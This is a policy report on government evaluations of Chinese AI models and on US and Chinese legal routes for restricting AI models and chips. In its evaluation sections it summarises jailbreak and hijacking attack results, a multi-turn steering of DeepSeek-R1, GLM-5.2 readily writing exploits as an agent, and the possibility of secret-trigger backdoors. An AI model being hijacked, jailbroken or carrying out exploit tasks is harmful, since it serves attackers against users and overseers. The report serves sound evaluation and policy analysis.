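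A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the scores. CAISI sets the scale so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. It rated V4 at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The formula predicts that on a task V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 succeeds about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. To express V4's lag in months, CAISI looked for an American model at V4's level and found GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

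A single ability score doesn't show the large differences between skills. V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and was within two points of it on both science tests. It was 14 points behind on a hacking test, 17 behind on a set of abstract puzzles, and 16 behind on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks made V4 look about level with American models only two months older. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

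V4 was also cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. DeepSeek had gone from more expensive to mostly cheaper in seven months, and CAISI listed this among its key findings.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers a model from a Beijing company, is the most thorough of the five reports. The testers say they downloaded the weights and ran the same compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer its customers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check their set-up, and used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the maths questions because scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. They also printed Z.ai's claims next to their own findings.

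The security results were mixed. The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, picking the best one for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. Attacks that an automated system tailored to the model did work, though GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks, but never refused when the testers set it to work as an agent on ten exploit-writing tasks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The summary that CAISI (2026) published on 17 July uses words such as "probably" and "mixed", and contains no quotation from the Commerce Secretary.

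A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint report on Moonshot's Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking. The model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks built on real flaws in the Chrome browser's software. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated attack against a company network, it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and the institutes say Kimi's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

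### Six questions to put to each report

| Report | Tests fixed before the results? | Tests public? | American models tested the same way? | Downloaded model or hosted service? | Developer's reply? | Does the headline follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Not stated in the press release | Some | Same tests | Downloaded | None in the press release | Only in part |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Capability tests reused, narrative test changed | Capability tests | Yes on capability, only GPT-5 on narratives | Not stated | None | Yes |
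| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Seven of nine | Yes | Downloaded | None, but its own scores appear | Yes, for these benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mostly the same as for V4 | Most capability tests, no security tests | Yes, with safeguard settings published | Downloaded | None, but its claims appear | Yes |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosting limited the choice | Some | On capability only | Hosted | None | Yes, for hacking |

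Fixing the tests in advance stops a tester from keeping only those that a rival's model fails, but a government can still decide whether to publish the results after seeing them. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and that the results then languished inside the government. In a letter of August 2026, Khanna cites press reports that CAISI was later blocked from publishing assessments, and asks why. He also complains that the agency has stopped publishing results on censorship. The reports on V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no narrative test, although this was the one subject the Action Plan had spelled out. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI dropped the test because the results were dull, because it doubted the method or because somebody objected. Publishing a schedule and promising to release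 each report, whatever the findings, would remove much of the doubt.

Testing two countries' models in the same way is difficult because safeguards come in two layers. Developers train a model to refuse, and they also run filters around their own service, which a downloaded model doesn't include. For the capability tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI used American models with these filters switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. For the security tests it switched the filters on, as the public would find them. Both choices make sense, but the security tests therefore compared a Chinese model without filters to American models with them. That comparison is useful to a company choosing between running GLM-5.2 itself and renting Claude, but finding out which country's developers train their models better would require a different test.

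In the Kimi K3 report, the American models had their filters off throughout. The finding that Kimi's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks may well be right, but the report has no comparable figure for the American models.

CAISI warns that testing models through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services could give different results from testing the downloaded weights, especially on security. Officials who cite a test of the weights as grounds to block an app are relying on a test of something else. The app can be safer than the weights because the developer can add filters, or riskier because users' questions go to servers in China.

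None of the published pages includes a reply from the Chinese developer. Two of the reports cite published claims by Z.ai and DeepSeek, but neither company had a chance there to dispute a result or point out a faulty setting. American developers have more contact with the testers, since they test under agreements with CAISI and presumably supplied the versions without filters. CAISI could send a Chinese company the draft, give it two weeks to reply, and print the reply in an appendix. This would take little effort, and the report would be stronger if the company replied and found no errors.

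### Eight months, four to seven, or four

Three estimates from 2026 of how far China is behind in AI seem to disagree. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the lag at four to seven months. Epoch AI, an American research institute that merges many benchmarks into one index, puts it at about four months.

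CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones in five areas: hacking, software, science, abstract puzzles and maths. The British institute compares open-weight models with closed ones, and only on hacking. Epoch also compares open with closed, but on general ability. In mid-2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so the comparisons overlapped. But a strong American open-weight model would shrink the gaps that the British institute and Epoch measure, even if China had not caught up.

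The two governments' testers also based their headline figures on comparisons with different models. In hacking tests, both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The British figure of nearly seven months comes from longer simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. On CAISI's broader measure, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. For V4, the British testers found a lag of five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven months on the simulated network.

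In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) interprets the larger gap on long attacks as a sign that open-weight models can look strong on narrow tests and still lack some general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. The British institute treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

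Cost findings also depend on which models the tester compares. CAISI compared V4 with a cheap American model and found that V4 cost less on most benchmarks but not all. The British institute compared it with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skill, and estimated that each solved task cost $0.28 with V4 and $12.50 with Opus.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, so a model four months behind an older rival can score well under half as much as the newest one. Rankings change quickly too. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one general index in July and ninth by September.

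Politicians can use a gap of any size to support their positions. Lutnick presented a large gap as proof of American dominance, while Khanna cites a gap of three to six months as a reason for more testing and firmer leadership at CAISI. It is therefore hard to guess whether political pressure would push the estimate up or down.

### The cases against and for the reports

Critics can point out that CAISI belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business. It is instructed to look for one government's propaganda, and its first report was published with a promotional statement from the minister. Its position is also insecure. According to Khanna, one director lasted four days in April 2026 and the next resigned in July after three months. In September 2026, the Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* (文化纵横) translated a report by an American think tank that wanted the Commerce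 Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The journal's introduction warned that claims of such "security threats" are mainly used to lobby for suppressing China. It questioned the motive but did not dispute any particular score.

The best evidence for the defence is the lack of published safety results from Chinese developers. An article in Just Security argues that American companies publish extensive safety tests while Chinese companies do not, and that foreign institutes widened this gap by examining mostly American models. The GLM-5.2 report supports the claim about Chinese companies for one important model, since Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. Without CAISI, a company considering GLM-5.2 would have had much less information about its safety.

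The later reports also include results that an agency writing propaganda would have left out, such as V4's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Including them counts in favour of the staff who run the tests, but it is weaker evidence about the officials who decide what to publish and how to announce it.

### Who else has found the same

CAISI and the British institute agreed on GLM-5.2's hacking skill, and this is the closest thing to a replication, since both used their own tasks as well as shared methods. But the two are partners, so their agreement would persuade Beijing less than a matching result from a neutral laboratory. Irregular, a private security company, also ran the model on its own machines. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong technical skills, best displayed on short, bounded tasks. Even CAISI's own score for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench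 changed from 21.4 per cent in one report to 24 per cent in the joint report that followed, without explanation.

Others had found DeepSeek easy to jailbreak months before CAISI did. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco, an American network company, tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and all of them worked. But 96 per cent also worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, and 26 per cent on an early version of OpenAI's o1. So the weakness was real but not unique to Chinese models. A writer for the Internet Governance Project informally repeated the exercise in Korean and also got past R1's safeguards without any technical skill.

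The 12-fold hijacking ratio has less independent support. In a later post, NIST repeated the general finding that DeepSeek's models are more vulnerable than leading American ones, but it cited the same evaluation. Outsiders can attack the same models themselves, but they can't repeat CAISI's more recent hijacking tests because those use a private benchmark.

Other testers agree that Chinese models repeat official narratives, but they disagree about how much the language of the question matters. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, tried ten false pro-China claims on five Chinese models and found almost the same behaviour in English and Mandarin, whereas CAISI had found large differences between the two languages. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine mostly accurately in English and Ukrainian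 but endorsed the Kremlin's line several times in Russian. The studies used such different questions that none of them really tests another's result.

When the writer of the Korean experiment first asked R1 directly whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, it acknowledged authoritarian policies but added that the Chinese people supported him. Over several turns, the writer led it to describe Xi's conduct as dictatorial, finally asking it to explain Xi's "dictatorial behavior". That last answer is sometimes offered as a rebuttal, but a narrative test should measure the first answer, because most users will get something like it.

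Some American politicians doubt that any test could clear a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint committee report of 20 November, warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is possible because a developer can train a model to misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger. But no good score could remove that suspicion, and Chinese officials could raise it about a closed American model that they are not allowed to examine.

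## From a finding to an import restriction, a cloud ban or a model control

American officials can restrict an AI model under several laws, none of which requires a safety evaluation. They may cite a test result, but they may also rely on where a company stores its data or which government can give it orders. Outsiders have to judge whether a finding led to a restriction from the reasons officials give, and officials don't publish reasons for every restriction.

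### Five legal routes

| Route | Who decides | What they need to show | Published? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement exclusion | The heads of Homeland Security, Defense and national intelligence, each for their own agencies | A supply-chain risk that goes beyond foreign ownership | Usually the order, but not the recommendation behind it | 30 days to object, then a federal appeals court |
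| Supply-chain rules on foreign technology | The Commerce Secretary | An undue or unacceptable risk from a foreign adversary's technology | Final bans | 30 days to object, then a federal court |
| Entity List | A committee led by the Commerce Department | Reasonable cause to believe that a company threatens national security or foreign policy | Yes | A request to the same committee |
| Defence authorisation acts | Congress, or the Pentagon for its list of Chinese military companies | Nothing for Congress, military links for the list | Yes, except classified parts | A federal court |
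| Export controls | The Commerce Department | A risky use or user abroad | Rules, but not letters to companies | Mainly within the department |

Procurement exclusion goes back to 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered agencies to stop using antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Congress then passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council of officials to examine risky suppliers (Mondaq, *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, 2025). The council includes intelligence, law-enforcement and defence agencies, as well as NIST, CAISI's parent body.

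eCFR's *Part 201-1—General Regulations* (2021) lists the factors that the council may weigh. They include what data a product can reach, whether it sends data abroad, which foreign laws bind the supplier, and how far the council can trust its evidence. The list also mentions the risk of using alternatives, so a council that looked at a Chinese model's hijacking rate could ask how American models did. If the council recommends a ban, it must summarise any significant contrary evidence and explain why milder measures would not work. But it does not normally publish its recommendations, so outsiders can't check how well it did either. The first public order under the act came in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss software company, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security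 Act* (2025).

This law defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage or manipulate a product in order to spy, disrupt or extract data. A finding that an outsider can hijack an agent and steal login codes fits that definition well. A finding that a model can be jailbroken fits less well, because the person manipulating the model is usually its own user.

A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Secretary a broader power over technology from "foreign adversaries", including China. It extends to private buyers, while procurement law covers only the government and its contractors. In June 2024 Commerce used this power to ban the sale of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but Commerce decided that no such measure would be enough, because the Russian government would still have power over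 the company. Commerce has not announced a similar ban on an AI model.

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a company, but doesn't stop them from using what the company makes. To list a company, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce agency that runs the list, needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable" facts. In January 2025 it listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, CAISI legally downloaded the company's GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. *DeepSeek Remains Unrestricted by US Government Amid Growing AI Competition* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government decided not to list DeepSeek. A listing would have made it harder for DeepSeek to buy American technology, but Americans could still have run its models.

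Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year and can write a ban into it. Late in 2025 it restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. An earlier act requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until 2030. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a company must also do commercial business and operate directly or indirectly in the United States to be listed. The Pentagon announced an updated list in February 2026, withdrew it, and published a new one in a June notice (Department of Defense, 2026). The Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. The Chinese manufacturers Hesai and DJI challenged their listings in court and lost in 2025.

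Under export controls, Commerce can require a licence for a particular export just by writing to the company. In April 2025 it sent Nvidia such a letter about sales of the H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record of the letter was Nvidia's filing to investors, according to The National Law Review. Commerce changed its position that July without publishing anything. A company can ask Commerce to reconsider, but Congress has exempted these decisions from most court review.

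### The order against DeepSeek

DHS used the procurement route against DeepSeek when Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026. DHS published the order in the Federal Register on 20 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but MeriTalk and IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) both date the order to 24 July.

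A US order required federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not ban private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

The order was published 88 days after it was signed. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), so their deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. DeepSeek's 60 days to appeal would have run out at about the same time if it received its notice in July. A software vendor with a DeepSeek model in its product may have heard about the ban only in October. Many contractors must now make a reasonable search for such products and report any they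 find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

IBTimes UK and MeriTalk together report six grounds for the order. Most concern DeepSeek's own app and online service and would not apply to a copy of the model that an agency ran on an American server.

| Ground | DeepSeek's app or online service | A copy on an American server |
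|---|---|---|
| The company's servers are in China, where the state has wide legal access to them | Applies | Does not apply |
| Opening an account reveals personal data and may allow DeepSeek to track users | Applies | Does not apply |
| Prompts could carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Applies only if other software sends the data out |
| The iPhone app has critical security flaws | Applies | Does not apply |
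| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | May apply | May apply |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Applies | Applies |

The evidence about the app came from NowSecure, a Chicago company that tests mobile software, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. NowSecure found that the app had switched off an iPhone protection that stops apps from sending unencrypted data. When it did encrypt data, it used an outdated method and stored the key inside the app, where anyone could extract it. Krebs on Security's *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek AI App* reported these findings in February 2025, more than 17 months before Mullin signed the order. A developer can fix such faults with an update, and none of the accounts of the order mentions a newer test.

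DHS also drew too much from this evidence. According to TechRadar, the department wrote that the models themselves might contain malware and cited the flaws in the iPhone app as support. Poor encryption in an app is a good reason not to install it, but it is not evidence of whether the model's weights are safe to run elsewhere.

The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders against DeepSeek. Neither order gives reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The law firm adds that the civilian order is broader because it covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek.

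### Did safety tests lead to the order?

The reported grounds for the order do not include CAISI's tests. The warning about biased or harmful content comes closest to what CAISI measured, but accounts of the order do not link that warning to any CAISI result.

The timing also suggests that CAISI's published tests did not lead to the ban. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Agriculture Department has blocked it since that day, according to FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*. The House of Representatives and NASA followed within days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI published its first report on DeepSeek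 eight months later.

Still, CAISI's unpublished tests of DeepSeek-R1 may have had some influence on the order, since NIST has a seat on the council that recommended it. The council's recommendation could contain the test results.

DHS cited flaws in an iPhone app and banned products unrelated to the app. The published tests would have been better evidence for the broadest part of its order, because the hijacking weakness that CAISI found in downloaded copies would matter to an agency even if no data went to China.

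The order is therefore weak evidence that safety evaluations drive bans. On the published grounds, DeepSeek could have made its models much harder to hijack and still have been excluded, because its servers would still be in China and subject to Chinese law. For the same reason, China would not have prevented the order by refusing to share safety tests.

The order can still be reasonable despite this, because a government does not need to test a model before deciding that its staff should not send work to servers in a rival country. The case for banning a copy that runs on American machines and sends nothing abroad is weaker. The council had to explain why a milder measure, such as allowing only such copies, would not be enough, but its explanation is in the recommendation, which is unpublished.

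A rule from the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, addresses part of the same concern without naming a country. It took effect on 19 October, the day DHS made its order public. According to ExecutiveGov, the rule bars contractors that supply language models to handle government data from selling that data or using it to train models. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that these contractors must also disclose certain changes and incidents, even if another company built the model.

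### The letter that cut off Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, six weeks before Mullin signed the DeepSeek order, Commerce restricted two American models. In a letter, it told Anthropic that no foreign person anywhere could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and Anthropic suspended access. Commerce never published the letter, but according to The National Law Review, it reportedly relied on controls meant to keep American technology away from foreign military intelligence services.

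Commerce has not published a safety finding to justify the letter either. The National Law Review describes the legal basis in detail but names no test, incident or jailbreak behind it. The clearest clue to the department's reasons is how the restriction ended. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", and on 1 July Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved institutions in the United States. This suggests officials were worried about misuse and wanted better safeguards before letting foreigners use the models. But an agreement about which customers Anthropic could serve might have led to the same outcome.

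The letter and the DeepSeek order deal with opposite risks, so different test results would matter for each. The letter kept foreigners from using an American model, which a government has a reason to do if the model is very good at hacking. The order kept American officials from using a Chinese model, and the relevant finding there would be that the model is easy to hijack.

A government also has more power over a model built at home. Only one company could provide Fable 5, and Commerce could reach it. The company could switch off access, add safeguards and ask for the restriction to end, all of which took 19 days. DHS could not have switched off DeepSeek's models because people around the world already had copies, so it could only tell American agencies to stop using them. DeepSeek had a right to object in writing, but it had no comparable working relationship with the officials who would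 decide.

In one respect Washington treated Anthropic more harshly than DeepSeek. The letter cut Anthropic off from foreign customers everywhere, while the DeepSeek order affected only government work. This is evidence against the claim that the United States restricts only its rivals' models. Anthropic already excluded most Chinese users, so the letter mainly hurt users in friendly countries. At the G7 summit that June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next", it would harm both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it.

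The US government had already used supply-chain law against Anthropic for reasons unrelated to a safety test. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "supply chain risk", according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A judge blocked parts of the action a month later. The episode shows how broadly officials can interpret "supply-chain risk" when they are in a dispute with a company, whether foreign or American.

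Commerce also has an older rule it could use to control model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, including some models trained abroad on American chips. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2026 The National Law Review wrote that Commerce had still not removed the text and, in its view, could start enforcing it again without notice. The rule covers the weights themselves, whereas the letter to Anthropic restricted access to models that stayed on the company's computers.

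### Proposals for American hosts

A cloud ban would stop American hosting companies from running Chinese models for their customers. The United States has no such ban, but officials have reportedly considered measures that would have much of the same effect. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarises a July 2026 Axios report that relied partly on unnamed sources. The reported options included putting Chinese AI companies on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and using an executive order to make American hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability.

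The Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Kimi K3 and White House staff changes then strengthened the supporters of restrictions. One source told Axios that the real approach was "slower and more durable" than a ban: purchasing rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies.

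Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to scare regulated businesses such as banks away from Chinese models. He thought it would probably avoid scaring the large cloud companies, because if they stopped hosting the models, start-ups would move to less reputable hosts. OpenAI competes with the Chinese developers, and The Decoder points out that restrictions would protect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from cheaper rivals.

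Safety evaluations could matter much more under a liability rule than they did in the DeepSeek order. If an American company hosted a Chinese model for a hospital and someone hijacked it to steal patient records, a court might ask whether the host should have expected this. A published CAISI report on the model's weakness would help show that it should have. Lawyers and insurers would therefore watch closely which models CAISI had tested. If CAISI published mainly on Chinese models, hosts of equally weak American models would face less evidence in court, even though their customers were in as much danger.

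Congress has produced more specific proposals. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House committees on homeland security and on China published a report with twelve recommendations, after a seven-month investigation. According to Yeni Şafak, they want to:

- ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, extending the existing restrictions beyond DeepSeek
- remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from buying them
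- support American open-weight models, make American technology easier to obtain abroad, and agree on common standards with allies
- set standards for identifying where a model came from, including an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models and components in a product
- improve the sharing of threat intelligence, the government's ability to test foreign models, and the reporting and investigation of AI-related cyber incidents
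- act against unauthorised distillation and look more closely at sales of American training data to Chinese laboratories

The committees examined three American companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere used a Moonshot AI model as the base for the main model in its Cursor coding tool. The committees did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. Their case for restrictions is therefore based on possible harms, including the risk that the models contain functions ordinary tests would miss.

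The proposals affect some groups much more than others.

| Who | In force | Proposed in Congress | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Bans on DeepSeek | A ban on all Chinese models | Further purchasing rules |
| Federal contractors | A ban on DeepSeek in government work | A ban on all Chinese models in government work | Further purchasing rules |
| Critical infrastructure | No general ban | Removal from sensitive functions | None specific |
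| American cloud hosts | No general ban | No general ban among the House recommendations that Yeni Şafak describes | Security duties and liability |
| Other companies and individuals | No general ban | Standards for labelling a model's origin | Sanctions, warnings and public pressure |

At least 17 US states had restricted DeepSeek on government systems by November 2025, but none had banned companies or individuals from using it on their own networks, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*.

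### Import bans on devices, but not on models

None of these measures restricts the import of an AI model itself. The closest examples concern hardware. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has banned imports of new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers, as Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) notes. Such devices need FCC approval before they can be sold in the United States, and customs officers can stop a shipment at a port. An AI model's weights are downloaded and need no approval.

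The FCC might still restrict devices that come with a Chinese model installed. It keeps a list of equipment and services that threaten national security, and it must update the list when the procurement council makes a specific determination about a supplier, according to Mondaq. In 2024 it added equipment with built-in Kaspersky software. A similar entry for DeepSeek could keep out phones or robots with a DeepSeek model installed, but it would not stop people from downloading the same model onto other phones. The reports on the DeepSeek order do not mention such an entry.

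The Commerce Department's power over technology from foreign adversaries would be better suited to a nationwide ban, because it covers software and private buyers. The Kaspersky ban shows that officials can use this power without stopping goods at the border. But Kaspersky's product became less useful once the company could no longer send updates, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer.

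### Why it is easier to ban an app than a model

An app depends on its developer's servers, so an agency can block it by blocking their addresses. An app store can also remove the download. Once the block works, users' data stops going to China, which was the main concern in the DeepSeek order. The Transportation Department had trouble at first finding all the addresses, according to FedScoop, but the task is manageable. By mid-2025, the Agriculture Department had recorded only one attempt to reach DeepSeek.

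Downloaded weights have no such central point. Anyone with a copy can rename it, retrain it, or build it into another product, and blocking the developer's website won't affect existing copies. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and are the basis for about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. It also reports that Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter in mid-2026. A ban on American hosting would be easier to enforce than a ban on possession, but customers could move to foreign hosts or run the models themselves.

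Moving a customer from an American host to a foreign one could weaken security, because the new host might be less careful with the customer's data. Businesses would also lose models they use to defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face says open models can outperform commercial ones at this, although it hosts open models and has an interest in keeping them available.

Test results are more useful for judging a model's weights than an app. DeepSeek can fix its app in a day and make a finding out of date, but downloaded copies of its models keep the flaws that CAISI found. A buyer can also check that its file matches the one CAISI tested. This gives officials a reason to write restrictions on weights around specific models and uses. For example, they could forbid agencies to let an easily hijacked model read outside web pages but allow it to sort documents on an isolated computer.

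Enforcing even that rule would require agencies to know which models their suppliers use. Anysphere's customers could use Cursor without realising that its main model started out as Kimi. The House committees' proposed bill of materials would help, but an inspector who sees only a product's answers may not be able to tell whether the supplier filled it in truthfully.

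## How China uses security findings against American products

Chinese officials, like American ones, can restrict a foreign product without publishing a safety test. They have four main legal routes.

| Route | Who decides | What it covers | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity review | The Cyberspace Administration, with a dozen other government bodies | Products for critical infrastructure, and platforms that hold a lot of data | The outcome in some cases, but no technical report |
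| Registration of AI services | The Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices | Generative AI services for the public | The names of registered services, but not their test scores |
| Vulnerability warning | The industry ministry | Flaws in software and devices | The warning, the affected versions and some advice |
| Export licensing | The commerce and science ministries | Chinese technology going abroad | The list of controlled technologies, but not individual licences |

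Under Chinese rules revised in 2022, operators of critical infrastructure must apply for a cybersecurity review before they buy network products that could affect national security. The agencies involved can also start a review themselves. Reviewers consider whether someone could use the product to control or sabotage a system, and whether politics or a trade dispute might interrupt the supply. The supply criterion counts against almost any advanced American chip, because the US government can stop its export at short notice.

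Registration requires a test of what a model says. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first of which is incitement to overthrow the state. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

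A vulnerability warning is only advice, though Chinese companies have good reason to follow advice from the ministry that regulates them. Export licensing applies to China's own technology. When the first Trump administration tried to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business in 2020, Beijing added algorithms to its export control list, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

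### Micron, 2023

On 31 March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration opened a review of the products that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, sold in China. On 21 May it said the products had serious security problems and endangered the country's critical infrastructure. Operators of that infrastructure had to stop buying them.

The regulator did not name a chip, describe a flaw or mention an attack, so an independent laboratory had nothing to check. Some of Micron's products could have a security flaw. A solid-state drive, for example, contains a small processor whose software an attacker might alter. An ordinary memory chip stores data and returns it, so it is harder to see how one could send anything abroad.

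Micron said it was cooperating with the review and stood by the security of its products. The US Commerce Department said the restrictions had no basis in fact, but it had no more evidence than other outsiders. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China seven months before the decision, and had then put Micron's Chinese competitor YMTC on the Entity List. Retaliation is therefore a plausible motive, although such a motive would not prove the products safe.

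The effect on sales was large. In June 2023 Micron estimated that about half its sales to customers headquartered in China were at risk, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company planned to stop supplying server chips to Chinese data centres because that business had never recovered. It would still sell to Chinese carmakers and phone makers.

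### Nvidia's H20 chip, 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, to comply with American export limits. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons also came days after trade talks in Stockholm.

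The regulator claimed that the H20 contained technology for tracking it and shutting it down remotely, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). Its evidence was indirect. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* reports that the regulator cited American lawmakers' wish for exported chips to have tracking functions, and a statement by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's tracking technology was mature. But lawmakers would have had little need for a new requirement if they thought the chips already had these functions. The experts' remark, as the regulator reported it, shows at most that tracking is possible.

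Tracking a chip is feasible without a satellite receiver. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a built-in key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the number being sent, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could establish a chip's location in roughly this way. But the customer has to install it, so it is not evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

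Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that allowed remote access or control, according to Fortune (2025). The Cyberspace Administration published no test to contradict this, although Chinese companies already owned large numbers of H20 chips. The agency's engineers could have recorded what the chips sent over a network and published their method so that others could repeat the test.

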